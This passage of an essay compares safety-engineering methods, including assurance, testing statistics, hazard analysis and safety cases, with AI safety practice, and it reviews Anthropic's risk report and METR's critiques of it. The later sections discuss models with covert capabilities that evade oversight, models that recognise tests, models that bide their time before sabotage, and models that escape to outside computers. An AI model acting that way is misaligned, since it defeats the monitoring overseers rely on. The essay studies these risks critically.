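The arrival of chatbots explains much of the change in research priorities. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for keywords. Papers on generative AI rose from about 900 in 2022 to about 9,000 in 2025, while papers on AI safety rose from about 600 to more than 2,000. Safety research thus grew more slowly than research on the technology it mostly studied. The growth in papers on bias after 2021 also came partly from work on language models, so the same technology seems to have increased research on both safety and bias.

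In Silva and Oduro's data, the turning point came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers rose from 160 to 580. This was soon after ChatGPT appeared, but also after the Bletchley summit and the creation of government safety institutes, so the timing can't show what caused the rise.

Company incentives probably matter too. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies concentrate on harms that the law covers or that would put customers off. This fits the finding that companies published on invented facts and coding errors at twice the universities' rate, since those errors make a product worse. It would also explain why companies' technical documents covered discrimination and hate speech from the start, even though companies published little research on either. Strauss and colleagues also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology for the neglect of problems after release. They don't test this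 claim, and it can't easily explain why the universities' record was only slightly better.

Some subjects are easier to publish on. A researcher can run thousands of jailbreak attempts and have a program score them, and 94% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers used automated measures. Finding out whether a chatbot weakens people's skills may mean following them for months. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only 10 papers on threats to cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 in 2025, and none on the loss of skills. These are present harms, so a preference for catastrophic risk alone wouldn't explain why they received much less attention than discrimination and misinformation. Chalkidis and Søgaard say their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception, but ease of publication fits the numbers well.

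None of these studies can isolate the effect of the word "safety". To do that, researchers would have to compare groups that faced the same technology, funding and rules but used different names for the work. Britain's institute did drop the word, but it narrowed its remit on the same day. The studies also count papers, collaborations or dollars, none of which measures how much harm the work prevented.

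The career paths that Ahmed and colleagues describe might offer a more direct test of crowding out, because people who move into AI safety leave other work. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Records of their previous work would show whether they were leaving fairness research, but Ahmed and colleagues did not study the neighbouring communities in depth.

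Funders can also set narrow priorities without relying on the word "safety". Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A plan to investigate biased hiring would fail that test even if its author called it safety research.

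## Whether engineering methods fit general-purpose models

Safety engineers who want AI developers to adopt the older meaning of safety also want them to use the methods that went with it. Those methods rely on engineers knowing what a system is for, where it will run and how its critical parts work. Engineers may know none of these things about a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot.

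### Trusting the model as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and explain why in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). By "assurance" they mean justifying a claim that a system will do certain kinds of harm rarely or never. They describe a system as in one of four states: working normally, containing an error, having failed safely, or having failed unsafely. To keep it from failing, engineers use fault tolerance and fault avoidance (the 2004 taxonomy calls the latter fault prevention). If it fails anyway, failure management is meant to make the failure safe, as when a train comes to a halt. Resilience is the ability to recover from an unsafe failure, for instance by revising the signalling after a crash.

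Aircraft engineers rely mainly on fault avoidance, which is possible because they understand almost completely how their software works. Nobody understands a learned model that well, because its behaviour comes from training on examples. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rule out fault avoidance as the main strategy and put as little trust in the model as they can. They rely on simpler components around the model to catch its mistakes, and engineers build and check some of these components by conventional methods.

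Their model for this is a nuclear plant, where an operational system runs the reactor, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's safety target, but the limitation system helps avoid emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. In a driverless car, the main AI might detect an object ahead, classify it as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A conventional emergency backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. A second AI system, dedicated solely to safety, could act as the limitation system and change lanes before the backup had to brake.

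This arrangement is hardest to build when the guard also has to perceive the world, because a guard that relies on the main system's perception of the road will share its mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs, and the only ones they consider fully assured have a conventional backup. They suggest giving a car several of these backups, each for narrow conditions. For example, one could use radar and emergency braking in heavy traffic.

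Conventional guards work best when a simple program can recognize a dangerous output. For the hospital's chatbot, such a program could compare every recommended dose with a table of maximum doses. No simple program can tell whether the chatbot is keeping a patient worried, or whether an agent has hidden something harmful in a long piece of code.

Part of the argument is now dated. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby still expected language models to fail often for lack of an explicit model of the world, though they allowed that an implicit one might emerge. Language models have become far more capable since then. But a model can be right almost every time without anyone understanding why, and fault avoidance is impossible without that understanding.

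### Why testing is not enough

A developer who can't explain a model might hope to test it instead. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

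Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure. The table applies the rule to four levels of assurance that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, treating each rate as failures per hour.

| Assurance | Failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
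| Modest | 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 months |
| Strong | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340 years |
| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 340,000 years |

Airliners need strong assurance because regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby thought existential risks might call for the exceptional level of assurance, though they described all these allocations as speculative.

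They also argue that if a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about a 50–50 chance of running for another $n$ hours without failing. So even a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years, would give only even odds that the system will run for another billion hours without failing.

Driverless taxis show how slowly such evidence builds up. Even if nobody had died in a crash over the 271 million miles Waymo analysed, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be about 11 per billion miles. American drivers have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Waymo's record is good evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but no record of that length could show by itself that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

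Airliners can still be certified because engineers have evidence beyond test results. If examining the design has made engineers 95% confident that a system contains no relevant faults, they can be at least 95% confident that it will not fail, however long it runs. Failure-free tests can only raise that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say that, with this initial confidence, $n$ failure-free hours can support a prediction about the next $10n$. A new system that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year might need only 10,000 hours of testing, and the first year's experience can support the claim for the second. Without the initial 95%, a version of the 50–50 rule gives only a 1 in 11 chance that the same prediction holds. Koopman objects that relying on accumulated experience exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but answer that the initial risk must already be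 tolerable.

Developers of learned models have no good way to reach the initial 95%. They do have one advantage over aircraft makers: they can run three million test conversations quite quickly. Those tests could support a claim of one failure in a million if the conversations were a random sample of real use and somebody could reliably tell which ones had failed. Bloomfield and Rushby say that typical AI benchmarks don't meet these statistical conditions. The calculation also assumes the future will resemble the past, which doesn't hold if attackers search for weaknesses or the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

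### No specification and no fixed setting

The main objection to using engineering methods is that nobody can say what would count as a failure of a general-purpose model. A brake has a specification and is made for a particular vehicle, whereas a language model may be used both to write poems and to manage a company's servers. Its developer often doesn't know who will use it or what other software it will work with.

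Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), a paper for a conference held by Britain's AI Safety Institute. They divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps:

| Step | Example for an autopilot | Difficulty with a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Aircraft, weather, sensors, crew | Differs with every product |
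| 2. State what the system must do | Hold altitude within a set range | Users may ask for almost anything |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose drops without a command | They depend on steps 1 and 2 |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | They depend on the hazards |
| 5. Check that the requirements cover the hazards | Review what a faulty sensor could do | Nobody has a full list of hazards |
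| 6. Specify how the system works | Design of the control software | Training, not a designer, settles the details |
| 7. Verify the result | Code review, analysis, tests | The model's workings are opaque |
| 8. Make the overall case for safety | Supports a decision to let it fly | It depends on the other seven |

Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any learned system, but the missing specification also affects steps 1 to 5, and experience with aircraft suggests that those earlier steps matter more. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from inadequate verification of software against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that didn't deal with the hazards. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

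They reply that whoever builds a product from the model has to carry out the first five steps. A hospital knows what its medicine chatbot is for and who will use it. Narrowing the task also removes some hazards, because a chatbot that gives medical advice doesn't need to pass on requests about hacking. American regulators treat conventional software in much the same way, certifying aircraft, engines and propellers but not software on its own. The model's developer would then have to tell the hospital which general claims about the model it can rely on.

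This works less well for a general assistant, because its developer also sells it and the product has no narrower purpose. It is also demanding for the hospital, which can't examine how the model works and may not be told when an update changes its behaviour.

For some tasks, such as producing a schedule or a piece of code, Bloomfield and Rushby would ignore how an opaque model produced its output if a conventional tool can verify that the output meets its requirements. But the tool might not be able to check a very original design. Software for simulating aircraft, for example, may fail on an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ.

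A more ambitious proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", would combine a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a program that proves the AI will meet the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this covers only three of the eight steps and leaves out hazard analysis, which is one of the most difficult and failure-prone of them.

A developer can also define failure without a complete specification, as the 2004 taxonomy allowed, by naming outcomes that must not happen. "The model must not copy itself out of the company's computers" is a usable requirement whatever else the model does. A company that uses its own models for research, as OpenAI was doing before the break-in at Hugging Face, also knows the setting, the permissions and the surrounding software. The objection is therefore weakest for some of the dangers of advanced systems that worry people most.

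### Trials of hazard analysis

Analysts have tried hazard analysis on several AI systems. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of what controls what, including people and organisations. For each control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the action is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. In the hospital, one control action would be referring a patient to a pharmacist. The chatbot might fail to refer a patient when a dose is uncertain, refer them after they have taken the medicine, or refer patients so often that they stop paying attention. The analyst then works out what could cause each of these failures.

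Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a learned system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. Bloomfield and Rushby report that both analyses revealed previously unrecognised hazards arising from the way people and organisations used the system. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, reported a similar result from applying STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, to models that generate images from text. The study examined how developers prepared the data, connected the model to other models and used the result. Neither method was designed to find social or ethical harms, but the researchers identified some with both. Many of the problems lay in the interactions between models, users and development teams.

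These results support Leveson's view that an analysis of the model alone will miss hazards. They don't show how many hazards the analysts missed, because nobody had a complete list to compare with theirs. All three systems had a fairly definite function, which a general-purpose model lacks.

The methods may need new questions. In one older technique, analysts ask what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive" to that list. They also recommend asking what a careless or malicious person could do in the system's position. That would have helped with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Within a day, users had taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

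Engineers can't always remove a hazard they have found. If analysts expect racial bias, developers can leave race out of the training data, but the model may infer it from other data, such as a postcode. Bloomfield and Rushby propose having the system repeat each decision with a different race assigned and comparing the results. They admit this is weak evidence, although it might be enough for a less critical system if proper statistical tests supported it.

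### Safety cases for advanced AI

In a safety case, engineers divide a main claim, such as "this reactor is acceptably safe", into smaller and smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no further information would change the conclusion. That is a very high standard for general-purpose models, because researchers keep discovering new kinds of behaviour in them.

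*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and colleagues at the University of York, adapts the safety case to AI, including general-purpose models. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case considers safety alongside matters such as privacy and equity. An integrated case connects the technical evidence with the social and ethical questions a system raises. A grounded case keeps to established principles, such as judging a system in its context and demanding more evidence where the risk is greater. These requirements help to stop a developer from arguing only about the model. But engineers mostly lack the evidence they would need to make such an argument for learned models, and a structure for the argument can't supply it.

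Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that safety cases are the right place to start. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on the test. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about the risk, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and independent scientists could judge the investigators' work.

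Cotra's proposal partly overlaps with safety engineering. Airlines and manufacturers report accidents and lesser incidents, and investigators study them. Engineers learned what an aircraft safety case should contain partly from these investigations. AI developers are trying to write safety cases before they have much comparable knowledge.

### A risk report and its reviewers

Anthropic has come close to publishing safety cases for its models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. By August 2026 the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

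Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that estimate on eight claims, and it names eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or escaping to outside computers. This partly answers a complaint of Bloomfield and Rushby's, that people speak of existential risk without analysing how the harm would come about. In outline, the argument treats the expected harm from each kind of misalignment as a product:

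$$P(\text{misalignment present}) \times \text{harm if nobody stops it} \times \text{share that safeguards miss}.$$

For known misalignment, the first factor is high because Anthropic has seen examples, so the argument depends on the other two being low. For severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and has gone unnoticed, Anthropic says that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument then depends mostly on the first factor being low, and Anthropic considers such misalignment very unlikely.

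Much of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", or abilities to get around the company's oversight without leaving signs. If they had such abilities, Anthropic's failure to observe serious misalignment would mean much less, and its monitoring would also stop less of the harm. As an imaginary example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if Claim 1 is true and 1 in 100 if it is false. Somebody who is 95% sure of the claim should estimate the risk at

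$$0.95\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}+0.05\times\frac{1}{100}\approx\frac{6}{10{,}000},$$

and more than four-fifths of that comes from the 5% of doubt. The report lists the possibility of stronger covert abilities among its limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples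 that the public version left out also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Limited ability is a good reason for calling something safe. A motor too weak to injure anyone doesn't need a guard. But the motor's power stays the same, while AI companies try to make each model more capable than the last, so an argument from limited ability has to be made again for every new model. The argument also depends on measuring ability correctly, which is harder if a model can hide what it can do.

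Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to remove passages or veto publication, whereas an aircraft maker has no such veto over its regulator. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

An earlier METR review shows how difficult it is to assess a model's safety without the kind of understanding that engineers have of an aircraft. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. By the 50–50 rule, a few weeks without a major incident support a prediction about only the next few weeks, and a model waiting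 for a better opportunity for sabotage would have the same record.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about models that automate AI research, which might speed up development beyond people's ability to manage it. In May, METR found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. For the August report, it had much more access, including to extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An engineer would want to settle whether a warning threshold had been crossed before relying on it, even if nothing had gone wrong.

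The same Anthropic report lists several safeguards outside the model, including monitoring, isolated test environments and filters that block some actions. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or layered defences in the company and government frameworks they examined, and compared relying on adjustments to the model to a fox guarding a henhouse. Such safeguards work only if they are running, and The Next Web reports that for 11 months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. No test of the model or the filter would have found that fault, but a hazard analysis that included the company's procedures might have.
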